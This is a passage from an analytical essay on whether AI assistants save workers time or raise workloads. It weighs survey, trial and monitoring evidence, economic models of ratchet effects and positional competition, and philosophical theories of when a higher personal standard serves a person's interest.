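People with long days may also be more likely to take up AI. In Suh and Oh's survey, people who worked ten more hours a week were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use AI, even among those with similar jobs and education. If workers' weekly hours typically vary by about ten, this would produce a gap of only about 11 minutes a day between users and non-users, far less than ActivTrak found. But ActivTrak's averages probably reflect other differences. Managers and analysts may use AI more than data entry clerks and also have longer days. Someone who spends longer at the computer also has more chances to open an AI tool and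 be counted as a user.

ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells tools for measuring how AI affects a workforce, and companies have more reason to buy them if AI doesn't save time by itself. The figures may still be accurate, but they can't show that AI lengthened anyone's day. A stronger analysis would follow the same workers from before they started using AI, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

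### Hours, intensity and leisure compared

| Study | Hours | Intensity | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues, randomised trial | Email down 3.6 hours a week for regular users; no data on total hours | Same number of conversations answered in less time | Less email outside working hours |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish registers and survey | No average change above 2% in recorded hours | 85% of users moved saved time to other tasks | Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure |
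| Suh and Oh, Korean survey | Actual working time down 3.8% among users | Time saved unrelated to change in output | On-the-job leisure up 1.3 percentage points |
| Blank and colleagues, home browsing | No data on paid work | Productive browsing time unchanged, but with a wide margin of error | Leisure browsing up about 4.5 times, with a very wide margin of error |
| Jiang and colleagues, American diaries | Up 3.75 hours a week with higher AI exposure | No data | Down 3.85 hours a week |
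| ActivTrak, monitoring software | Workday span 48 to 90 minutes longer for users | Span includes breaks | No data |

Some of these results could describe the same person. Suppose the email worker saves 40 minutes on email, spends 30 of them on reports and 10 on a longer coffee break, and then answers that one message at half past six. The payroll record doesn't change. The email program shows a large saving, a precise diary shows eight minutes less work, and monitoring software shows a workday that is 90 minutes longer. In a survey about how they used the saved time, the worker would probably answer "other tasks".

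Even similar surveys can give different answers. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* describes an October 2026 poll for Hubstaff, another company that sells software for tracking work. In that poll, 26% of AI users said they put saved time into extra work, compared with 85% in the Danish survey who moved it to other tasks. American workers may have behaved differently, but "extra work" also sounds like more than the job requires, while "other tasks" could be part of the normal job.

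### Who keeps the saved time?

People may keep the time AI saves them if their targets are fixed or they set their own, but lose it to extra work if someone else can ask for more. None of these studies tested this directly, but several compared groups with different amounts of control over their work.

The best support comes from Jiang and colleagues, who ranked occupations by how far AI complements them, meaning that it makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. A typical step up this ranking went with 2.8 more hours of work a week. Where employers had the most trouble keeping skilled staff, the increase was 2.9 hours smaller than elsewhere. Workers there can more easily refuse extra work or leave. A second measure of workers' bargaining power, based on how many employers compete for them, showed the same pattern, but the difference was smaller (0.75 hours) and the evidence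 weaker.

They also studied AI that monitors workers. After the move to remote work in 2020, employees in occupations more exposed to this kind of AI worked about 2.2 hours a week longer than those in less exposed ones. Self-employed people, who have no employer to watch them, showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that hours rise when somebody else can check and ask for more. But self-employed people were only about a tenth of the sample, and monitoring tools differ from assistants that people use to do their own work.

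The Copilot trial also loosely fits. People saved time on email, which they could manage as they liked, but not in meetings, which they had to arrange with others. The trial shows who could change the task, but it doesn't show who set the target or what happened to most of the saved time.

In Denmark, about 8% of chatbot users took on entirely new tasks when their employers had no chatbot policy, tools or training, compared with about 17% when employers promoted chatbots. This could mean that employers who promote chatbots find more work for people to do. But their workers also used chatbots more, and some of the new tasks, such as checking AI output, come with using a chatbot whatever the employer wants.

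*Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers don't say the same. Bosses usually have more control over their workload than their staff do, so we would expect this difference if that control affects whether AI shortens the working day. But this is weak evidence, because bosses can also hand work to other people, and those who paid for AI may want to believe that it works.

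The Korean results suggest that who sets a target may matter less than whether it rises when people finish early. Suh and Oh think workers could take the time they saved as leisure because their output quotas were often "fixed or sticky". If this is right, the workers could benefit even if they didn't set their own quotas. A clerk whose manager wants 30 forms a day, and never asks for more, can keep whatever time AI saves, but a freelance designer may raise her own target every month and keep none of it.

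Households are also a difficult case because they set their own targets. Blank and colleagues found that they spent more leisure time online, but the time they spent on productive tasks doesn't seem to have fallen, so they may have raised their targets as well.

A proper test would give an assistant to everyone in many teams, so that colleagues' expectations could change, and freeze the targets of a random half of the teams. Researchers would then compare working time, breaks and the quality of the work, using diaries as well as software logs. The test would probably have to run longer than the Copilot trial's six months, because managers who review targets once a year might not have raised them by then.

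## Who raises the bar when AI makes work faster?

Freezing targets would show how much of the extra work comes from employers. People may also ask more of themselves once a task gets easier, or do more because their colleagues do, even if everyone involved would rather stop. The email worker who now sends three paragraphs within the hour may be proud of the replies, trying to meet a department target, or afraid of looking slow. The replies would look the same in all three cases, but changing the department's target would help only in the second.

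### Doing more without being asked

From April to December 2025, Ranganathan and Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed the office two days a week, followed the company's internal channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews with engineers, designers, product managers and others. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't make anyone use them. Their Harvard Business Review article, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprints in full as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reports that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

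Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Like the person who starts writing up meetings once a write-up takes five minutes, they were attempting work that had been too hard or too slow without the assistant. Employees also worked during what used to be pauses, prompting the AI over lunch, in meetings, or just before leaving their desks so that it could run while they were away. They kept several jobs going at once, for example by writing code themselves while the AI wrote another version.

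Each prompt took little time and felt more like chatting than working. Ye told Counts in an interview for the university that people talked about momentum when describing prompting, but sometimes felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. This could happen if people decide on each prompt separately, because one more may be worth sending every time, even for someone who would never have agreed in advance to give up all their breaks.

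In a blog post named after the article, the software developer Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work. He often runs two or three projects in parallel and feels nearly drained after an hour or two. He also knows people who are losing sleep because they can't resist "just one more prompt".

The Berkeley study had no comparison group, so we can't conclude that AI caused the changes. A similar company without AI might have had a busy eight months too. The article gives no measurements of hours or output, and Ye says the researchers started without a fixed hypothesis and noticed the pattern along the way. This is a good way to discover how people come to do more, but not to estimate how many people do. The Korean workers in Suh and Oh's survey, for instance, took part of their saved time as breaks.

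### Why success raises the next goal

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied people's level of aspiration, the result they aim for the next time they do a familiar task. Hoppe, a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin in Berlin, gave people simple tasks such as throwing rings onto pegs and watched how they reacted to their results. Whether they felt successful depended less on their score than on whether they had reached their own goal. They usually aimed higher after a success and lower after a failure. Lewin, Dembo, Festinger and Sears reviewed the research in 1944 and found the same tendency in many experiments. People also typically set their next goal a little above their last result.

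One explanation is that people get little satisfaction from doing something they were certain they could do, and don't feel bad about failing at something impossible. The goals that matter to them are near the limit of their ability, and that limit moves as they improve.

An assistant can move that limit in a day. Suppose the email worker used to finish 20 replies by late afternoon and go home satisfied. With the assistant, they finish by 11 a.m., which no longer feels like much of an achievement, so they aim for 30. If they manage 30, they aim for 32. The worker still wants a goal that takes some effort to reach, but it now takes more replies to satisfy them, which means *A* in the earlier formula has gone up.

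The same research suggests that a purely personal standard can come down. If the assistant goes offline and the worker misses the goal of 32 several days running, they will probably start to aim lower. If the goal stays at 32 for months despite repeated failure, someone else, such as a manager or a client, is probably helping to keep it there. But the experiments used short tasks with little at stake, so it's hard to say how quickly someone would give up a standard they had built their working day around.

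### Do users know how well they are doing?

People set their next goal by how well they think they did, which may differ from how well they actually did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the second of their two experiments, one group used ChatGPT and the other worked alone. The researchers promised extra pay to participants who accurately guessed their own scores.

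| Group | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 people with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| 207 people without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

AI users clearly overrated their performance, but people working without AI did too, by about the same amount. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and people's guesses of their own scores by 3.5. If people aim slightly above what they think they achieved, the AI users would aim higher mainly because they actually did better. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

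The first experiment suggested that people overrate themselves more when they use AI. But it compared its 246 AI users with participants in an older study by other researchers, so the second experiment is the better test.

According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, many participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. Someone who works this way has few chances to notice a mistake.

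Koch (2026) proposes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that people judge their ability by what they produce with AI, so their confidence grows faster than their understanding. The first experiment contains a small test of this idea. Before the session, participants thought they could solve 11.64 of the problems without AI, and afterwards they thought they could have solved 11.61. About an hour with ChatGPT evidently didn't persuade them that they had become better at logic. A year of daily use might, but Koch acknowledges that the direct evidence covers only a narrow range of tasks.

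People can also underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted how many of six test questions they would get right, and on average they did better than they had predicted. People who had practised without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had practised with an ordinary assistant by 0.53, but the differences between the study's groups could easily be due to chance.

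Misjudging time could affect someone's workload more than misjudging skill. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks but actually used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved them time or effort. Suppose the email worker believes a reply takes two minutes with the assistant when it takes four, including checking. If they promise 60 replies a day, they will spend four hours on them instead of two, a heavier workload than they meant to take on.

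### When good work becomes the new target

Employers can raise the bar by watching what their workers achieve and then asking for that much every time. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Weitzman analysed it in a 1980 article as the "ratchet principle". The standard example was Soviet planning, in which a factory that beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so its manager had a reason not to do too well.

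Suppose a clerk has a target of 20 insurance claims a day, with a $2 bonus for each claim above it and a $2 penalty for each claim below it. With an AI assistant, the clerk can now process 30 a day, but would want $1.20 to make up for the effort of each extra claim. If the target stays at 20, the clerk gains 80 cents on each of the ten extra claims, or $8 a day, and is happy to do them.

Now suppose the clerk will stay for two years, and the employer will set the second year's target equal to the first year's output.

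| Clerk's choice | Gain per day, year 1 | Gain per day, year 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 30 in both years | $8 | −$12 | −$4 |
| Process 20, then 30 | $0 | $8 | $8 |

A clerk who processes 30 claims in the first year has to process 30 in the second to meet the target, which takes extra effort worth $12 a day and earns no bonus. A clerk who hides the assistant's speed for a year does better, because each extra claim in the first year earns 80 cents but costs $2 in lost bonus later.

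This can happen even if the target rises by less than the full amount. If the employer raises it by half of whatever the clerk achieved above 20, each extra claim still costs the clerk $1 in the second year, more than the 80 cents it earned. The clerk earns more by hiding the extra speed whenever the target rises by more than 40% of the excess. The employer also loses, because it gets 20 claims a day in the first year when it could have had 30. Both sides would gain from a promise to leave the target alone, but the clerk knows that an employer that has seen 30 claims a day will be tempted to break it.

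Some workers hide the time AI saves them. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic collected using an AI interviewer. One software developer described finishing an investigation in 16 minutes, not telling the employer, and taking the rest of the day off to start a long weekend. Developers at this company share their AI tools with one another but hide them from management. Consultants on fixed-price contracts also hid their time savings from clients.

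These stories fit the ratchet effect, though the developer may simply have wanted a day off. It's also hard to say how common this is. Van Nuenen and colleagues found that AI obscured, or could obscure, how much effort went into the work in 38% of the interviews, and that most of these workers did little to prevent it. But this includes people who hand in AI-assisted work without mentioning how long it took, even if they aren't trying to keep their targets from rising.

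Hiding may also explain why some workers keep the time they save. Suh and Oh expect the Korean time savings to raise production only if companies change their incentives to reward more output instead of time saved. If companies do this, workers who now take longer breaks could lose them.

Some managers raise targets before they see what their workers can do with AI. For *Technostress in the Age of AI*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries about difficult experiences with AI. One said that because the company had AI, "Management now expects us to deliver features way faster". Hiding one's speed doesn't help here, because the target rises when the tool arrives, regardless of anyone's results. It's also riskier for workers, because a manager who guesses may demand more than the tool can deliver, whereas the clerk's employer knew that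 30 claims a day were possible.

When asked what had made their work harder or more stressful, 59 of the 121 described extra work or heavier demands. Much of this was checking and correcting what the AI had written, so it didn't all come from managers. Only ten described changes in workplace expectations, responsibilities or relationships, although more raised the subject when answering other questions. Thirteen reported no difficult experience. Because people were asked for bad experiences, we can't use these numbers to estimate how often AI leads managers to demand more.

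Companies sometimes set targets for how much employees use AI. *When Less Is More* (2026) points out that workers can meet such targets by repeating prompts or asking trivial questions. The study followed a firm that lowered a demanding usage target in some branches before others. After the change, employees used AI less, and the mix of uses changed. A usage target can add to people's work even when nobody wants more or better results, because the extra prompts count whether or not they help.

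### How many workers say expectations have risen?

Two surveys asked AI users whether people expected more of them at work. Their headline figures are 29% and 46%.

| | Public sector survey | Hubstaff poll |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by | Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) | EconoTimes |
| Date | March 2025 | October 2026 |
| People surveyed | 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries | 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs |
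| Who ran it | Researchers, mostly from the Alan Turing Institute | Pollfish, for Hubstaff |
| AI users who said expectations had risen | 29% | 46% |

The 17-point gap isn't good evidence that pressure grew between 2025 and 2026, because the surveys covered different jobs and countries and asked different questions. Both surveys used online participants, and neither weighted its results to match the wider workforce.

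The average in the public sector survey combines countries with very different results. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari and colleagues found that more than half of South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the US. South Africans made up a quarter of the sample, but these figures imply that they were more than half of everyone who said expectations had risen. The South African participants were younger than the others and more likely to be supervisors or work in technology, so the difference may not be due to country.

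Among Americans alone, the gap between the surveys is wider, with fewer than 20% in the public sector survey against 46% in the Hubstaff poll. But 39% of the Americans in the public sector survey worked in education, while everyone in the Hubstaff poll had a computer-based job. Nearly half of the technology workers in the public sector survey said AI had raised expectations, close to the Hubstaff figure. About half of those technology workers were South African, though, which makes the match less informative.

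Hubstaff sells time-tracking software, so it has an interest in the subject. Its chief executive said the October poll showed that most organisations weren't "capturing" the time AI saves employees. But only 5% of users said expectations had fallen, and it's not obvious why the sponsor would want that number low.

The poll also suggests that people can face higher expectations and still save time. When asked what they did with the time they saved, 39% said they finished work earlier, and fewer said they did extra work. Some of those who finished earlier may also have had more to do, if AI saved more time than the new demands took.

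A third survey, by the consulting firm BCG (2026), asked a broader question and found that 72% of 11,749 workers thought AI had considerably changed the skills expected in their roles. Different skills don't necessarily mean more work. A translator who now edits machine translations, for example, could have the same workload as before. None of these results shows who raised expectations. A worker might report higher expectations because of a new target or because colleagues had begun answering faster.

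### Work that moves to somebody else

A person's workload can grow even if nobody raises a target or a standard, because a colleague's AI use gives them more to check. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting code that their colleagues had produced with AI. Unlike the product manager's experiment, this extra review was not voluntary. The engineers also coached people who were "vibe-coding", or describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. Many requests for this help came up in chats or at someone's desk, so they might not have appeared in a formal record of the engineers' work.

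In the Hubstaff poll, 53% of AI users said that at least once a month they received AI-assisted work that needed substantial correction, and 45% said they spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing such work. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters who said AI saved them time also said they had to watch for fraud because candidates were using AI too. Measuring only the time it takes to write a program or an application leaves out the time spent checking or fixing it.

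*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how faster drafts can slow down a whole workflow. In its example, a team needs about an hour to do a task by hand. With AI, it needs only half an hour to check a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the team misses and has to repair later. A repair takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average, so a task with AI takes an average of 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours of the team's attention, nine minutes less than by hand.

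Tasks can still wait longer in the queue, because one long repair holds up everything behind it. The average wait depends on the average of the *squared* task times, which gives a lot of weight to the rare long ones. If *λ* is the number of tasks arriving per hour and *T* is the time a task takes, the formula is

average wait = λ × average of T² ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × average of T))

In this example, *T*² averages 1.10 for work by hand and about 1.63 with AI. When a new task arrives every two hours on average, the wait before the team starts on it is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At more than about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because the team is so busy that saving nine minutes per task matters more than the occasional long repair.

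This comparison assumes the number of tasks stays the same. If AI makes it easy for colleagues to submit work and they send 50% more, 0.75 tasks arrive per hour and the average wait with AI grows to about an hour and 40 minutes. The team also spends 64% of its time on these tasks instead of 50%, although each task takes less time than before.

Busy reviewers may also check less carefully. In the model, a reviewer skips any draft whose chance of an error is below a certain threshold. The threshold rises when other work is waiting, because each minute of checking delays more tasks. In one example, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets longer and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer passes a draft with a 30% chance of an error without checking it. These numbers are made up for illustration, but the example shows how a reviewer could become overloaded and lower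 their standards while the people sending them drafts believe everyone is saving time.

### Keeping up with colleagues

Colleagues can also raise the bar for each other, even when no manager asks for more. Akerlof described one version in 1976 as a "rat race". He imagined an employer who can't tell directly which workers are able, but can see how fast an assembly line they are willing to work on. Less able workers find fast lines harder to bear. Able workers choose a faster line than they would like, because on a slower one they would be paid as if they were less able.

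Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor found a similar pattern in large American law firms in 1996. Firms wanted partners who were willing to work hard, so they treated long hours as a sign of this when deciding whom to promote. A young lawyer who preferred shorter hours had to work long ones to avoid standing out. Many of the lawyers they surveyed said they would rather work fewer hours than earn more.

A small game shows how an AI assistant could start such a race. Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a bonus. If neither answers messages at night, each ends up with 3 points of well-being. Answering at night lowers a person's well-being by *c* points. If only one of them does it, that person looks more committed and gains 1 point from the other. If both do it, neither looks more committed, so no points move between them.

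| | Neither replies | Only Ana replies | Both reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 3 each | Ana 4 − *c*, Ben 2 | 3 − *c* each |
| Without the assistant, *c* = 2 | 3 each | Ana 2, Ben 2 | 1 each |
| With the assistant, *c* = 0.5 | 3 each | Ana 3.5, Ben 2 | 2.5 each |

Without the assistant, Ana has no reason to reply. Replying would take her from 3 points to 2 if Ben doesn't reply, and from 2 to 1 if he does. The assistant makes replying easier, so it now takes her from 3 to 3.5 if Ben doesn't reply and from 2 to 2.5 if he does. She is better off replying either way, and so is Ben. Both therefore reply and end up with 2.5 points each, less than the 3 they had without the assistant.

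Neither of them wants to work at night or has become more ambitious. This is *positional competition*, in which the reward depends on doing more than others, so no one gains when everyone makes the same effort. The competition starts as soon as *c* falls below 1, the amount a person can gain by being the only one to reply.

Ana and Ben would lose almost nothing by both replying if *c* were nearly zero, but a better assistant reduces only the part of *c* that comes from writing the reply. Having to watch the phone for messages is also part of *c*, as it is with email after hours. If watching takes 0.4 points from each of them, they will each lose at least that much however good the assistant gets.

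The result also depends on the replies having no value beyond the impression they make. Suppose each reply is worth *v* points to the colleague who receives it. When both reply, each gets 3 − *c* + *v*. With *c* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.2, each gets 2.7 points, which is less than the 3 they get when neither replies. With *v* at 0.8, each gets 3.3. Both are better off replying whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

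The assistant can even solve an existing problem. Suppose an evening reply is worth 2.5 points to the recipient. Without the assistant, the sender loses 2 points by replying and gains at most 1, so neither Ana nor Ben replies, although each would have 3.5 points if both did. With the assistant, both reply and each gets 5. A rule against evening replies would protect Ana and Ben if a reply is worth 0.2 points to the recipient, but would hurt them if it is worth 2.5.

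If the value goes to a client instead, Ana and Ben still get only 2.5 points each. The replies may be worthwhile overall, but Ana and Ben are worse off unless the employer passes some of the benefit on to them.

Academic publishing could develop in a similar way. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) presents a model in which AI helps every researcher write better papers, journals respond by raising their requirements, and researchers have to write longer and more technical papers to keep the same chance of publication. This result depends on the number of places in prestigious journals staying fixed. The model also treats the extra effort as largely wasted, which may be too pessimistic if some of the additional checks catch real mistakes.

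Some workers seem to see such a race coming and try to avoid it. One person interviewed for *The Fabricated Front* edits AI-written reports before sending them to colleagues and sometimes considers adding a grammatical mistake. This person said that appearing perfect is dangerous because "people start expecting certain standards from you" and colleagues may begin to feel inadequate. The ratchet effect gives workers a reason to hide their speed from a manager, but this worker wants to hide quality from colleagues, even if that takes extra work.

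### How to tell the sources apart

The sources of pressure often reinforce each other. Ranganathan and Ye found that people at the Berkeley company began doing more voluntarily, and that expectations of speed then rose as others saw what had become normal. In Ye's words, "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". An employee interviewed near the end of the study might have sincerely blamed colleagues for a change that the employee had helped to start. To establish where the pressure began, researchers would have to follow people from the beginning and record when each person started doing more and when anyone first asked for it.

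Experiments could separate the sources more reliably by changing one of them at a time.

| Change | If users raise their own standards | If employers raise targets | If colleagues compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use the assistant for work that nobody else will see | They still do more | They do no more than before | They do no more than before |
| The employer promises not to raise targets | Little changes | Required work stops growing | Little changes |
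| The whole team agrees not to reply at night | People resist or get around the rule | The rule helps only if targets allow it | People welcome the rule |

Researchers can't tell from private work alone whether people have raised their standards or the work just takes less effort, so they would still need to take the assistant away. Even then, the result could mislead them. An early-years educator interviewed for *The Fabricated Front* has an AI write observations for parents in the educator's own style, and now worries that someone would notice a drop in quality if the AI stopped. Without the AI, this person might spend hours trying to match its work for fear of being found out, which researchers could mistake for a higher personal standard.

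Researchers who look only at output could also misread the effect of frozen targets. If workers have been hiding how fast they are, a believable promise not to raise the target makes it safe to stop, so measured output could rise even though pressure has fallen. Researchers would need to ask people how much of their work was required, and check whether they were free to leave once that work was done.

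A survey could test some of this without an experiment. It could ask people whether they would stop replying at night if everyone else continued, and whether they would want a rule that applied to everyone. With the assistant, Ana wouldn't stop alone, because she would drop from 2.5 points to 2, but she would vote for the rule, because it would bring her back to 3. Someone who replies at night because they enjoy an empty inbox would probably neither stop alone nor want the rule. Someone whose manager demands night replies might want the rule but doubt that it would work unless the manager agreed to it.

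Employers could sometimes end a race between colleagues even if they didn't start it. In a company, the point that Ana takes from Ben is often a bonus or promotion that a manager awards. If the manager stopped treating evening replies as a sign of commitment, and Ana and Ben believed it, neither would gain by being the only one to reply in the evening.

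## When is a higher standard in the user's own interest?

Even if employers stopped rewarding evening replies, some people would keep sending them, either happily or wishing they could stop. To decide whether an assistant has helped these people, we need an account of what is good for a person whose standards have changed.

Suppose the email worker now sends 20 three-paragraph replies a day, and the 80 minutes that the assistant might have saved are gone. A friend complains on the worker's behalf. The complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

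1. Delegating email to the assistant raised the worker's standard.
2. The worker didn't choose the rise.
3. The worker would reject the higher standard on reflection.
4. Therefore, the assistant failed the worker.

The first premise can be tested, for example by taking the assistant offline. The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all the premises are true. If the higher standard uses up only 30 of the 80 minutes, the worker may regret losing those 30 and still be glad to have the other 50. If a manager demanded the longer replies, the worker's complaint is mainly against the manager.

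Philosophers and economists have mostly argued about choice and reflection. Here is how their main theories bear on the complaint:

| Theory | The higher standard is good for the worker if... | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Present desires | The worker wants it now | Whether the worker rejects it, with no reflection needed |
| Second-order desires | The worker wants to act on the desire to meet it | Whether the worker would reject it on reflection |
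| Informed adviser | A fully informed version of the worker would want the worker to want it | Whether the worker would reject it on reflection |
| History of the desire | The worker came to want it in a way they can accept | Whether the worker chose it, or would have |
| Behavioural welfare economics | The worker never picks the old standard when both are available | Whether the worker rejects it, judging by actual choices |

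### Wanting it, and wanting to want it

The simplest theory is that people are better off when they get what they want. On this theory, the worker is better off because they want to send three-paragraph replies and do send them. An advantage of the theory is that nobody else gets to tell the worker what is good for them. But people often want something because they are mistaken about it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

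The theory also works poorly when something changes what people want. The worker wants and sends short replies in January, but wants and sends long ones in December. Judged by present desires, nothing is wrong in either month, even though by December the worker has 80 fewer minutes a day than they might have had.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as polish a reply. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be your will, meaning the desire you act on.

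Frankfurt describes a drug addict who wants the drug but wants to act on the desire to stay off it. A worker who polishes replies at nine in the evening but wishes they could stop has a much milder version of this conflict, because they are following a higher standard they don't endorse. Another worker may polish replies just as late and endorse the standard because they like being that thorough.

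Frankfurt was writing about free will, though, and a person can freely endorse something that is bad for them. Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it's unclear why it should take priority over the others. The worker might wish to care less about email only because a podcast made perfectionism sound unhealthy. The assistant could also change desires at both levels. After a year of being thanked for thorough replies, the worker may want to write them and be proud of being someone who does.

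### What would a better-informed self want?

We could instead ask what the worker would want if they weren't mistaken about anything. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has complete knowledge of A's psychology, history and circumstances and reasons about it all without error. For Railton, what is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. It doesn't depend on what A+ wants for A+, because the two have different needs. For instance, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

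Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his situation, not because Lonnie-Plus favours them. Lonnie-Plus would simply respond correctly to those facts.

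An adviser to the email worker would know whether anyone reads the third paragraph, what else the worker could do with 80 minutes a day and how each choice would feel. This gives the friend's complaint a definite meaning. It also means the worker could be wrong about their own standard, setting it too high or too low.

Rosati made two objections to such theories in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that the adviser may care about things that don't matter to the person. For example, the adviser of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults has to understand how this feels to them, which takes empathy. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want.

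Rosati's second objection is that such an adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of ignoring their feelings is partly choosing what sort of person to become. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives might no longer have the settled character needed to prefer one. Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves that such an adviser is impossible, and he suggests that she might accept a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing.

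Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. An article crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong covers four of his objections. Two concern an adviser who lives every possible life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and finally remembers them all. Remembering a life might be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Sobel also worries that an adviser used to perfection might think an ordinary person would be better off dead.

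None of this matters much for email, because a worker can compare a month of short replies with a month of long ones without having lived every possible life. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want for a person is limited by what it could reliably convey to them. A colleague may convey most of what the worker needs to know by saying that nobody reads past the first paragraph.

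Sobel's remaining objection is harder to avoid. A person's outlook changes over time, so they have a different adviser at each moment, and these advisers may disagree. Railton defines what is good for a person at a given time, and says in a footnote that he can't go into how interests change.

### Does it matter how the standard rose?

The friend also complains that the worker never chose the higher standard. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate *adaptive preference formation*. The fox's wants shrink to fit his options through a process he isn't aware of. If we judged only by his desires, keeping him away from the grapes wouldn't harm him, which seems wrong. Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as a Stoic might.

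An assistant has the opposite effect, since the worker can do more and comes to want more. But the process may be just as blind. Elster thought preferences that people acquire through learning and experience deserve more respect, and that one sign of learning is that the preference survives a return to the old conditions. If the withdrawal test shows that the worker still wants to send long replies without the assistant, perhaps they have learned what a good reply can do. But habit or pressure from colleagues could also explain the result.

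Christman offered a more general test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. They must also be able to think clearly about it, without manipulation or self-deception. Suppose the worker's replies grew by a sentence every few weeks because the assistant always drafted slightly more than the worker would have written. On Christman's account, a worker who was shown a year of these replies would have grounds for complaint if they felt tricked, but not if they liked where they had ended up.

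Hardly anyone chose their standards of spelling or table manners, and most people are content with them. So it isn't enough for the friend to show that the worker didn't choose the higher standard.

The main objection to judging desires by their history is that a bad process can have a good result. A pianist who hated a strict teacher at ten may be grateful at thirty. Someone can also openly and freely adopt a standard that makes them miserable. The worker who looks through the sent mail in December will judge it by the standards they hold by then.

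### What choices can show

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, but the same person may choose differently in different circumstances. The email worker plans in the morning to send short replies and leave early, but in the afternoon, with a long draft already on the screen, the worker sends it.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious rule for such cases. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice between the same options changes with circumstances such as the time of day or a pre-written draft, the rule doesn't rank those options. By this rule, neither short nor long replies are better for the worker.

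The rule can settle more cases if we have grounds to exclude some choices. Suppose the worker sends a long reply after misreading a message as a request for detail. Bernheim and Rangel would let us ignore that choice, because the worker misunderstood the situation. If every choice to send a long reply turned out to be a mistake like this one, short replies would be better for the worker.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object more broadly to trying to discover what people really want by correcting their choices. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and try to recover that agent's preferences, although psychology gives no reason to believe the agent exists. The worker may know exactly who reads the replies and still feel ambitious at ten o'clock and tired at four. Neither feeling is a mistake, so correcting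 mistakes won't reveal which is the true preference. Bernheim and Rangel can accept this because their rule may leave options unranked, but when it does, it can't settle the friend's complaint either.

### When the earlier and later selves disagree

All these theories face a harder problem if the assistant changes the person who does the reflecting. Suppose the worker thinks carefully in January and concludes that short replies are fine and that a year of long ones would be a waste. The worker's standard rises anyway, and in December, after thinking just as carefully, the worker finds the January replies curt and wouldn't go back. So whether the worker would reject the higher standard on reflection depends on when we ask.

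We have some reason to trust the December worker, who has tried both standards, but that worker has also got used to the thanks and may have forgotten what it was like to leave early. If we always trusted the later self, we would approve of any tool that changed its users thoroughly enough. Always trusting the earlier self would be no better, because we would then have to object when someone went to an opera reluctantly and came to love it.

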